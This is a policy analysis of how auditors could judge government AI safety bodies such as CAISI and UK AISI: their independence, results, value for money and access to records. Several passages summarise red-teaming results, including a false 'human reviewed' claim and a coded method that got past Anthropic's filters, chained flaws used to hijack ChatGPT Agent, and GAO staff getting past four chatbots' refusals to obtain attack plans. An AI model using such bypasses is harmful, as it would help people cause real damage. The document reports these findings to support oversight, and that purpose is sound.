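Every assessment of a named model on NIST's list since the centre became CAISI in June 2025 covers a Chinese model. The most recent test of an American model on the list dates from the Biden administration, when the centre worked with UK AISI. Publication on American models had therefore largely stopped a year before the reported pause, so an auditor who looked only at the June instruction would miss most of the change.

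The centre does have results for American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off. On 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The report does not name the American models, so readers cannot tell which products are much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

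CAISI also seems to have stopped publishing findings on censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre's November 2025 evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered censorship. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the centre had left such findings out of its latest evaluations. He also asked why its model assessments had been blocked.

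The key findings on GLM-5.2 include nothing on censorship. The Kimi K3 report doesn't cover it either, but that omission is weaker evidence because the report was preliminary and dealt only with cyber abilities. The centre may have stopped testing for censorship, or it may have tested and kept the results. An auditor could quickly find out which from the centre's files.

The public accounts do not show whether the White House lifted the June pause, narrowed it or never meant it to cover Chinese models. The auditor would need to see the instruction and ask who gave it, under what authority and when it ended.

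The October plan would have moved three senior officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, the centre's staff had instead been asked to report there informally, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### The case for closeness to government

An institute's findings are useful only if someone acts on them, and people close to power are more likely to be heard. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre's leaders might have been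 included in those discussions if they had worked in the White House.

Transformer contrasts this with UK AISI, whose chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and appears to have more influence across government than CAISSI. Its closeness to government may explain some of that influence, but it also has a much larger budget and, by Transformer's count, more than three times CAISSI's staff. Leung's two jobs give the institute a direct route to the prime minister, but could make it awkward to publish a finding that embarrasses him.

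Supporters of the American arrangement similarly argued that moving closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, ABC News reports.

The best argument for restricting publication is that a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for criminals. According to Budd's letter, Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results of the agency's classified tests with developers and researchers.

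The danger of disclosure does not fully explain which findings the centre publishes. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre publicly reported that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so Z.ai cannot fix the copies already in circulation. If the centre can safely publish a general warning about that model, it could probably publish something similar about an American model whose developer has already fixed the flaw. The real reason for the difference may be that the centre promised American developers confidentiality in return for access. If so, companies would be influencing what the centre publishes, and an auditor who checked only for White House influence would miss it.

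ABC News reports that critics fear officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Keeping the centre in the Commerce Department would not remove that risk, because the department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it for this reason. The old offshore drilling regulator had a similar conflict between safety and revenue.

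An informal reporting line also makes it harder for a legislature to establish who is responsible for a suppressed report. When a director formally reports to a named official, the legislature knows whom to question. If staff take informal requests from the White House while the Commerce Department remains officially in charge, each can blame the other.

### Testing for influence by ministers

Ministers are entitled to set policy, so an auditor has to separate legitimate direction from interference. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he announced that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", The Daily Signal reported. An auditor may think this is a poor purpose for a safety body, but the change was public, so voters can judge it. A minister who decides that the centre should test Chinese models first is also setting priorities. A minister who asks for a different result, or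 hides a result the public is relying on, is interfering.

The simplest test is to examine a register of every evaluation the body has finished, with the dates on which testers completed it, managers approved it, and someone published it or decided not to. The evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was published nine days after it was completed. If an equally routine evaluation of an American model has waited six months, the auditor should find out who is responsible for the delay. The register must also include work that testers abandoned after a conversation with an official, because otherwise it would miss the most effective interference.

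The auditor can also use drafts to sort ministers' changes in the same way as companies' changes, and should check summaries especially closely, since few legislators read further. An official can change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could be strengthened" without altering any data.

Informal pressure may never appear in a document, so the auditor also has to interview current and former staff, separately and in confidence. The Associated Press's sources were former officials who asked for anonymity to protect people still at the centre. Former staff are often the best witnesses because they no longer need the minister's approval, though someone the government has fired may hold a grudge. The auditor should ask everyone the same questions: whether anyone asked them to delay a report, drop a test or change a conclusion, who it was, and what happened next.

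An auditor with the right security clearance could test whether a government has security reasons for withholding reports by reading a sample of them and judging how much of each would be dangerous to publish. A government might truthfully say that it withholds more bad results than good ones because weak safeguards are riskier to reveal. The auditor should therefore also check whether it publishes the reports once the flaws are fixed. Suppose the government withheld ten reports last year because of unfixed flaws, and companies have since fixed the flaws described in eight of them. If the government has published seven of those eight, the security explanation looks sound, but if it has published none, the auditor should ask for another reason.

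The EU AI Office faces the equivalent risk inside the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. An auditor could take every case in which the office's staff recommended a formal demand or a fine, see which ones senior officials delayed, and check whether anyone responsible for trade had commented on them before the delay.

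## What results could an AI safety body be held to?

To judge an AI safety body's results, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened without the body's work. Even a body that has skilled testers and faces no improper pressure could make very little difference, because companies might ignore its findings or might have found the same flaws anyway.

### From testing a model to preventing harm

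The National Audit Office's *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016) is a guide for regulators that want to judge their own work. The main difficulty is that a regulator usually depends on other organisations for the results it wants. For an AI safety body, the chain looks like this:

1. Inputs: the body hires staff and pays for computing time.
2. Outputs: it tests a model and reports a flaw to the company.
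3. Company behaviour: the company fixes the flaw, or delays or limits the release.
4. Outcomes: fewer people suffer harm involving the model, or the harm is milder.

Many people besides the AI safety body affect what companies do and how much harm occurs, including the companies' own testers, rival developers, the police and criminals. The National Audit Office has found that some regulators count their own activities, which reveals little about harm, while others report outcomes without showing how much their work influenced those outcomes.

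In 2014-15, for example, trustees of workplace pension schemes passed 17,385 modules of the Pensions Regulator's online training, against a target of 13,000, and the regulator rated the result green. The number rose partly because new modules brought earlier users back. An auditor would still want to know whether the trustees ran their schemes any better.

In its 2010 audit of Ofcom, the NAO rated each possible measure by how much the regulator could influence it. A measure got a 1 if the regulator mattered more than anything else, a 2 if outside factors mattered equally, and a 3 if they mattered more. An auditor might rate measures for an AI safety body as follows:

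| Possible measure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Days the body takes to test a model | 1 | Its own staff do the work |
| Days a company takes to fix a flaw the body reported | 2 | It depends on a clear report and on the company's engineers |
| Number of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the country | 3 | It depends mostly on criminals, other models and victims' defences |

An AI safety body has most control over how fast it runs its tests, but the public cares much more about cyberattacks. Even long-established regulators struggle to connect their work with what the public wants. The NAO examined four such regulators in 2019 and concluded that none had a good overall understanding of its influence on consumer outcomes (Loveday, 2019).

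### What UK AISI counts

UK AISI mostly publishes outputs, such as the number of models it has tested. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reported "dozens" of vulnerabilities from work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise with the security company Grey Swan. These counts presumably use very different definitions of a vulnerability, so their sum would be meaningless. Beaumont did not say how many of the vulnerabilities had been fixed.

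The AI Security Institute also publishes figures that measure AI models rather than its own performance. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, shows that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. This is useful to know, but the models would have improved without government monitoring.

The best public evidence of fixes comes from two company posts published on 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both posts also cover CAISI's tests.

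| What testers found | Who found it | What the company reports doing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | Fixed product settings, changed enforcement and retrained its filters |
| Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | CAISI | Fixed them within one business day |
| A false claim that a human had reviewed the material, which got it past Anthropic's filter | Government testers | Patched the weakness |
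| A coded way of getting past Anthropic's safeguards on almost any topic | Government testers | Redesigned the safeguards |

These accounts are decent evidence that the tests led to the fixes, because they link particular flaws to particular changes. OpenAI also describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. But OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of fix, and both companies benefit from good relations with governments.

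The testers have added little evidence of their own. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts, and NIST says the same posts describe "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. An auditor should ask for the original flaw report, the company's record of the change, and a later test showing the attack no longer works.

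Someone else would probably have found some of the flaws. OpenAI had also run more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent seems less likely to have been made by others, because a less persistent team might have stopped too early. CAISI's testers first thought the two flaws they found were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents and succeeded about half the time.

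In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". The published record supports this only in part, because Anthropic states that government testers found flaws both before and after release.

One of UK AISI's measures comes closer to measuring an outcome. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The increase is good news, but it partly reflects improvements the companies would have made without UK AISI.

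Even a perfectly repaired safeguard may prevent harm only for a while. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal who could not get past the repaired safeguard might wait a few months and download an open model instead.

### The goals governments have published

The British science department, DSIT, has budgeted £240 million for UK AISI over the four years to March 2030. The stated purpose is to give the government a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. An auditor could test whether the institute is achieving this by asking officials what they learned from it and what they did differently as a result.

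The department's only main indicator in this area, a survey of adults' exposure to harmful online content, would be little help in judging UK AISI. The survey covers about 50 kinds of harm, and the share of adults who reported any of them fell from 68% in mid-2024 to 66% in mid-2025. UK AISI could become twice as good at finding dangerous flaws without noticeably changing that share.

DSIT's goals also change often, so an auditor would struggle to hold anyone to them. The National Audit Office (2025) noted that the department had replaced its 2024-25 priorities, which included the safe development and use of technology. The new priorities took effect in April 2025, and the department replaced them that December after a change of secretary of state. It never published the delivery plan for those eight months.

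In its first evaluation strategy, DSIT promised to make evaluation integral to its policy work. But when an MP asked in February 2026 how the department had assessed whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate, Narayan described UK AISI's purpose and gave no assessment (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

NIST's web page for CAISI lists the centre's functions but no targets. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, the centre also has 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. An auditor could check whether it had finished them, but that would measure outputs rather than outcomes. Any formal targets should be in the performance chapters of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

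The centre is funded for both safety and commercial reasons. NIST (2026) proposes raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, partly to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and partly to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI. An auditor should report on these goals separately so that strong AI exports don't hide weak testing.

The EU AI Office's parent directorate sets its yearly objectives in a management plan. The latest, the European Commission's *Management plan 2026* (2026), came out more than four months before the office could enforce its main rules. An internal document seen by Bertuzzi (2026) and reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* listed procedural rules for general-purpose models among the Commission's priorities for the year, but gave lower priority to the criteria for deciding which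 models pose a "systemic risk".

Those procedural rules took effect on 10 August. They cover how the Commission evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An auditor can now count the evaluations and cases and measure how long each stage takes. The number of fines would be a poor target, because an office that companies took seriously might rarely need to fine anyone.

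### Why an absence of disasters proves little

Suppose that without an AI safety body, a country would have a serious AI incident once every two years on average, or 0.5 a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in *t* years is e^(−0.5*t*). A body that did nothing would therefore have a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of overseeing three years without a serious incident.

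It takes about six years without an incident to bring that chance down to 5%, or about 60 years for a disaster expected once in 20 years.

A quiet period is still some evidence that the body works, though not enough to settle the matter. If the body halved the rate to 0.25 a year, the chance of three quiet years would be 47%, about twice the 22% for a useless body. An auditor who began by thinking the body equally likely to be useless or to halve the rate should be about 68% confident that it works after three quiet years.

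For the same reason, a single incident is weak evidence of failure. A body that halved the rate of serious incidents would still have a 53% chance of at least one in three years. A legislature that closed such a body after the first incident would be punishing it mostly for bad luck.

Nobody knows what the rate of AI disasters would be without the body. If more capable models were doubling it every year, from 0.5 to 1 to 2 disasters a year, the chance of three years without one would be only 3%, and such a record would look impressive. Ofcom and DSIT lacked a good baseline even for online harms that happen every day. For AI disasters, an auditor has to rely on more common events that come earlier in the chain leading to a disaster.

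### Flaws fixed before release

An AI safety body could be held to the number of flaws fixed before release, but the auditor must find out how many the company would have fixed anyway. Before the body reports its results, the company could give the auditor a sealed list of the flaws its own staff have found, for the auditor to compare with the body's list. Suppose the company lists 20 flaws, the body finds 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The body can claim credit for at most the 4 flaws missing from the company's list, since the company might have found some of those later.

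The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. The body found 8 of the company's 20, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws, and it found 12, then there are 30 in total. The two teams together found 24, so about 6 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

This comparison works only if the teams search separately. Anthropic gave government testers its documented vulnerabilities so that they would not have to search blindly. Sharing them was sensible for security, but it makes it hard to tell what the testers would have found alone. An auditor could arrange separate searches for a few models each year and let the teams share information on the rest.

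A body can inflate its count of flaws found by reporting one flaw in ten versions, or by choosing to test models with weak safeguards. The auditor should group flaws by cause and severity. Companies can also cheat, by blocking the exact words the testers used and declaring the flaw fixed. Repeating the attack in different words would expose this. Testing whether the body finds flaws deliberately planted in a model would give a further check.

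### Time from finding to repair

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone fixes it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reported that researchers at the cybersecurity firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still awaiting fixes.

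OpenAI's one-day repair for CAISI was much faster, but the comparison is not entirely fair because OpenAI could fix its own product. To estimate a body's influence, an auditor could compare how long the same company takes to fix flaws of similar severity. If it takes 5 days to fix flaws the government reports and 20 days to fix those private researchers report, the government's involvement probably helps. But the company may be moving engineers from private reports to government ones, so the auditor should also check whether flaws reported privately now take longer to fix than before.

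An average repair time can hide the worst cases because it leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose a company fixes six of ten flaws in an average of five days and leaves the other four open for more than six months. The safety body could truthfully report an average repair time of five days, but it should also report that 40% of the flaws were still open after 90 days.

A body could also tell a company about a flaw informally and file the official report only when a fix is ready. To prevent this, the auditor can measure from the date the flaw first appears in the test records.

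### Accuracy of warnings

Governments also use AI safety bodies to learn how AI is likely to advance. In December 2025, the UK government said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026, UK AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and found that even newer models had exceeded its earlier trends.

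After a year, models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long if the length doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. An official who had based a plan on the eight-month figure would therefore have prepared too slowly. That figure described past progress and was not strictly a forecast, and UK AISI deserves credit for revising it within months.

Tests can also become too easy to give useful warning. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network UK AISI had built for hacking tests. Once leading models can complete a test, it is much less useful for measuring how far the next ones have advanced. An auditor could measure how long the institute takes to replace such a test.

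To estimate what the body's warnings add, the auditor could ask officials and independent forecasters to write down their own predictions before they read the body's. If the body's predictions are no more accurate than theirs, it has told the government little that it could not have learned elsewhere. If they are more accurate, the auditor should find out whether anyone used them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will inform policy decisions, so the department should be able to name decisions they have informed.

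A body can protect its record by predicting only what is nearly certain, or by using words such as "could" that no event can contradict. To prevent this, it should record dated predictions with probabilities in a register, which the auditor can keep sealed if publication would help criminals. About eight in ten of the events that the body gives an 80% chance should happen. The auditor should count separately any warning that led a company to fix the problem, because the warning succeeded even if the predicted event didn't happen.

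### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a criminal getting usable instructions for a weapon from a model shortly before the police arrest him. The National Audit Office advises regulators that recurring small problems may indicate wider failure.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose a country averages 0.5 serious incidents a year and 40 near misses for each one, which makes 20 near misses a year. If it then has only 10 in a year, the probability of a count that low by chance alone is about 1%. One year of near-miss data would be much more informative than three years without a serious incident, provided that near misses have the same causes as serious incidents and people report them consistently.

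Because AI use is growing, near misses might rise even if a body is successful. Suppose that after a body starts testing for cyberattacks, near misses involving them rise from 20 to 30 a year, while near misses involving fraud, which it does not test for, rise from 20 to 40. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the body prevented about 10 near misses a year. This estimate would be too high if criminals had switched from hacking to fraud.

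A body could most easily improve its result on this measure by not looking for near misses, so an auditor should report how many cases the body examined as well as how many near misses it counted. The auditor should also include near misses the body itself caused, such as the one in UK AISI's July 2026 test, in which a human maintainer rejected a model's malicious code.

### Changes to release decisions

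A body has clearly influenced a company if its findings lead the company to postpone a release or restrict who can use a model. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's describes such a case. The companies may have kept one private, or the testers may have found nothing that the companies could not fix in time.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, surveys a sample of organisations after its inspections and asks what they did as a result. An AI safety body could do the same, but companies might exaggerate to please it. A better method is to have the company record its release plan with the auditor before seeing the body's findings. If the company planned a full public release on 1 March but instead gave the model only to 50 security firms until May, the auditor can ask which finding led to the change.

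A company could cheat by recording a reckless plan so that its real plan looks like a concession. The auditor can check the recorded plan against contracts, advertising and staff messages from the same week. The safety body could also push for unnecessary delays to make itself look influential, and a legislature that sets a target for changed decisions will encourage it to do so. A careful test that correctly finds a model safe enough to release is also useful, even though it doesn't change the company's decision.

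### Value for money

Auditors need to compare the cost of each result as well as total budgets. If one body spends £60 million a year and finds 30 serious flaws that companies would have missed, it spends £2 million per flaw. A body that spends £10 million a year and finds 2 such flaws has a smaller budget but spends £5 million per flaw. The Food Standards Agency similarly tracks the cost of inspecting each animal for meat hygiene, but the NAO warns that such figures mean little unless the auditor also checks the quality of the work.

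A body's budget also leaves out the burden it places on others. During the 2025 tests, OpenAI's staff met UK AISI about once a week and built special versions of the company's systems for the tests. If tests delay a release, customers wait longer for a useful product. Delay can also harm security, because defenders use the same models as attackers. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI described using advanced models to find security mistakes in its research platform.

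An auditor should count false alarms separately from delays that make a model safer. Suppose a body tests 20 models a year, 2 of which are dangerous. It catches both but also delays 6 safe models by two weeks each. If each week of delay costs the company and its customers £5 million, the false alarms cost £60 million. Delays to repair the dangerous models also cost money, but they make those models safer.

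The benefits are much harder to price. The Office of Fair Trading, a former British consumer regulator, estimated that its work saved consumers at least £452 million a year between 2011 and 2014. It could do this because overcharging is common and shows up in prices, but there is no similar record of disasters that were prevented.

The auditor can instead work out how much a body would have to achieve to justify its cost. UK AISI costs £66 million a year. Suppose its tests cost companies and the public another £34 million, making £100 million in total. If the disaster it guards against would cost £10 billion, the institute pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost £100 billion, a tenth of a point is enough. Nobody could measure a change that small, but legislators would at least know how large a reduction they would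 have to believe in to justify the cost.

An auditor should not give an overall verdict on an AI safety body if reasonable assumptions about how likely a disaster is, and how much damage it would do, could make the body look either excellent or worthless. It should publish the range of results and explain which assumption affects it most. It can still judge whether the body overpaid for computing power, repeated another agency's tests for no reason or took too long to report flaws.

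An auditor that declines to give a verdict should not excuse bad records. If the body could have tracked which flaws companies fixed but did not, the auditor should report that as a failure and set a date to look again. Some verdicts also do not depend on the odds of a disaster. For example, a body that found 20 serious flaws and never told the companies would be poor value whatever the odds.

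## Do auditors have the access and expertise to judge an AI safety body?

An auditor can use the tests described so far only if it can see an AI safety body's files and understand them. The GAO, the NAO and the European Court of Auditors have strong legal rights to a public body's records, but much weaker rights to an AI company's. Understanding the files may be harder than getting them, because most auditors have no experience testing AI models.

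### How the GAO gets records

A section of the US Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, requires agencies to give the GAO the information it needs about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency holds back a record, the GAO can take these steps:

1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority and the reason for the request.
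2. The agency has 20 days to describe the record and explain why it is withholding it.
3. If the GAO still has not seen the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general and Congress, among others.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue. A court can punish an official who disobeys its order.

A lawsuit therefore cannot start until at least 40 days after the agency receives the letter, and the court may take much longer to decide. In the best-known case of this kind, a federal judge in 2002 dismissed the GAO's lawsuit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue. Congress amended the law in 2017 to authorise such lawsuits and require courts to respect that authority.

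The GAO cannot sue at all in three situations:

- The record relates to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the Comptroller General.
- The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. This works only for records that public records law already lets the government withhold as internal deliberations or law enforcement material.

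The intelligence exception could apply to AI testing, because the National Security Agency leads the government's classified benchmarking of models. If the president designated that work as foreign intelligence, the GAO could still ask for the results but could not sue for them. CAISI's unclassified evaluations should be easier to get.

These enforcement steps apply only to records, so the GAO can't use them to make an official sit for an interview.

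### British and European rights

The NAO's rights of access come from the National Audit Act 1983. Its part on *Economy, Efficiency and Effectiveness Examinations* gives the Comptroller and Auditor General access to any document that the audited body holds or controls and that is reasonably needed for a value-for-money examination. Anyone who holds or is accountable for such a document must also explain it. A UK AISI scientist who wrote an evaluation would therefore have to answer the auditor's questions about it.

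The section sets no penalty for refusing. The NAO's main leverage is probably that the department's accounting officer would have to defend the refusal in public before the Public Accounts Committee.

Article 287(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Court of Auditors examine records inside the EU institutions and on the premises of anyone who receives payments from the EU budget. The EU's *Financial Regulation* (2020), in a version since replaced, let the Court question any official responsible for spending or revenue. That power covered the manager who approved a testing budget more clearly than the scientist who interpreted the results. But the regulation's chapter on *External audit* also required institutions to provide all the information the Court considered necessary, which should have covered the scientist's notes. The Court describes its rights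 under the current rules just as broadly in its *Data Protection Statement*. It cannot fine an institution that refuses, but it can sue in the EU's Court of Justice to protect its rights.

| Evidence | GAO auditing CAISSI | NAO auditing UK AISI | European Court of Auditors auditing the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own test results and drafts | Yes, with the exceptions above | Yes | Yes |
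| A tester's explanation of a result | Cannot compel an interview | Yes, if it is needed to understand a document | Probably, as necessary information |
| A company's internal tests that the body never received | Only if a law or the company's agreement gives access | No | Not normally, but the office could demand them |

### Records that only a company holds

Suppose a company tells the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that it ran 400 tests for sabotage and found nothing, and sends a two-page summary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could read the summary in CAISI's files, but not the 400 transcripts on the company's servers. The GAO can subpoena a company only for records that a law, or the company's agreement, already entitles it to see.

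CAISI could solve this by having developers agree, in its testing agreements, to let the GAO see the records of any test whose results they share with the government. The GAO could then enforce that promise with a subpoena. Congress could also write the right into law. An earlier law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *General Duties and Powers*, gave the GAO access to the records of contractors and grant recipients, among others.

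The GAO has to keep a record as confidential as the supplying agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaking as the agency's staff. Companies could still reasonably object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

In Britain, the memoranda between the government and AI companies could entitle UK AISI to retrieve test records from a company. If so, the NAO could argue that the institute controls those records, though lawyers might disagree. Access is less of a problem in the EU, because the AI Office can demand documents from companies and the Court of Auditors can read whatever the office receives.

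An auditor can still learn something about CAISSI without the company's records. If CAISSI accepted the two-page summary without asking for any transcripts, the auditor can prove this from CAISSI's files alone and report it as a finding.

### Two refusals by the White House

Officials at OMB and at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, declined to meet GAO auditors for their September 2025 review of federal AI requirements. OSTP did send written feedback on the findings.

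The refusal probably did little harm to that review, which listed 94 requirements and described ten oversight and advisory groups. The auditors could find most of that information in published laws and orders, and officials elsewhere, including at the Commerce Department, did give interviews. A similar refusal would harm an audit of CAISSI far more, because an auditor who wants to know why the centre dropped a test needs to ask follow-up questions, and a written reply gives officials time to agree on an answer. OSTP's head, Michael Kratsios, is one of the two White House officials whom the commerce secretary reportedly invited to co-manage the centre in 2026.

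The GAO disclosed the refusal in one sentence, where it described its methods. Auditors of an AI safety body should report any refusal in the summary and say which conclusions it weakened.

In autumn 2026 the administration also refused to disclose documents on its voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, though this dispute was about public records law, not an auditor's rights. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government then withheld key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to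 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government's letter of 30 October lists 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withholds every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records were:

- the seven-page framework
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 messages to AI companies, naming "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release

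The GAO would have a stronger claim to these papers than a nonprofit does. For the 28 messages, the government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and business confidentiality. These grounds do not by themselves stop the GAO from suing. To block a suit, the president would have to designate the activities as foreign intelligence, or the government would have to point to a statute that specifically keeps the records from the Comptroller General.

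The framework could be harder to get. The government cited internal deliberations among its reasons for withholding it, and that is one of the grounds the president or the OMB director can use to block a lawsuit. The GAO might therefore win access to the list of trusted partners but not to the rules for testing the models.

Congress has already made the GAO's access explicit for one part of the White House. Staff at OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs must give the GAO the information it requires, according to Counsel Stack's *Access to information*. A similar provision for OSTP and the National Cyber Director would make it harder for them to argue that the GAO has no authority to ask, though the same exceptions would still apply.

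### Reporting on secret evidence

An auditor who has seen secret evidence may not be able to publish it. Two common solutions are to put the evidence in a classified annex, a separate part of the report for people with security clearance, or to describe it to legislators in a closed briefing. The law on the GAO's access does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress. In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General decides whether and how to report results, according to the NAO's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016).

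Both methods help only partly. If an auditor makes 12 findings about an AI safety body and puts the worst three in a classified annex, anyone who reads only the public report will think the body is better than it is. A legislator who reads the annex can't quote it in a debate or show it to an independent scientist. The annex also can't include findings from records the government never gave the auditor.

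The auditor should therefore publish a verdict on every criterion, even where the evidence is secret. It should also state how many findings it left out of the public report and who decided they were secret. If the audited body made that decision, someone else should check it.

The GAO's work on chatbots shows that an auditor can publish a useful result without the dangerous details. Its November 2026 report states that all four chatbots it tested helped plan an attack. The report omits the prompts and the plans, and does not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

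### The GAO's technical staff and its chatbot tests

The GAO probably has more technical expertise than most audit offices. It has a science and technology team, a chief scientist, and a laboratory where staff try out new tools. Much of its technical work explains a technology to Congress and sets out policy options. For example, *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, reports that defenders struggle to test AI security tools and suggests expanding the environments for testing them. Another brief examines how benchmarks and auditing tools could help address weaknesses in generative AI.

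In spring 2026 the GAO tested chatbots itself, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools. It chose four of the most widely used: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO staff did not tell the developers about the tests, according to FedScoop. The GAO ran two scenarios, one involving a bomb and one involving economic damage, each on two of the chatbots.

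All four chatbots showed some resistance by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. The auditors got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The auditors checked the plans through their own research and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were viable. The information was not new, but the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

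One company pointed out that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third suggestions of something less harmful. This is a weak defence, because an attacker needs only one useful answer. All four companies told the GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

Anthropic objected to the comparison between chatbots. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, which is too few to rank them. Getting past a safeguard once shows that it can fail, but not how often. To measure how much a chatbot helps, testers would also need to give the same task to people who had only a search engine.

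The tests show that the GAO can plan an attack on a chatbot's safeguards, carry it out and find experts to check the result, which takes technical skill that few people would expect of an auditor. But the GAO was doing the work of an AI safety institute, not judging how well an institute does it. It may be good at the work and still be a poor judge of others who do it.

### Using AI and judging those who test it

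The GAO and the NAO both published AI strategies in 2026. The strategies deal mostly with using AI in auditors' own work and auditing public bodies that use AI, and neither skill is enough to judge an AI safety body.

| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Using AI | Search 20,000 emails for any mention of a delayed report |
| Auditing a public body that uses AI | Check whether a benefits office's software treats claimants fairly |
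| Judging people who test AI | Decide whether testers gave up too early, or missed signs that a model was hiding what it could do |

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) is mainly about the office's own use of AI. On a three-level maturity scale (foundational, developing and advanced), GAO rates itself "developing" in four areas, including its workforce, and "foundational" in data and infrastructure. GAO brought back the post of chief technology officer in June 2026 and is preparing courses that will include training on how to audit agencies' use of AI. The strategy does not give the number of staff who could assess a test of an advanced model.

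The GAO has also had a framework for auditing AI since 2021, with questions about governance, data, performance and monitoring. Some of these questions, such as whether an agency keeps good records, would suit an AI safety body. But the GAO wrote the framework for agencies that use AI in their programmes, so an auditor would need to add questions about whether the body's tests measure what they are supposed to.

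The strategy from the NAO (2026) treats using AI and "assuring" AI, meaning checking how government uses it, as separate skills, each with its own timetable. For assurance, it expects:

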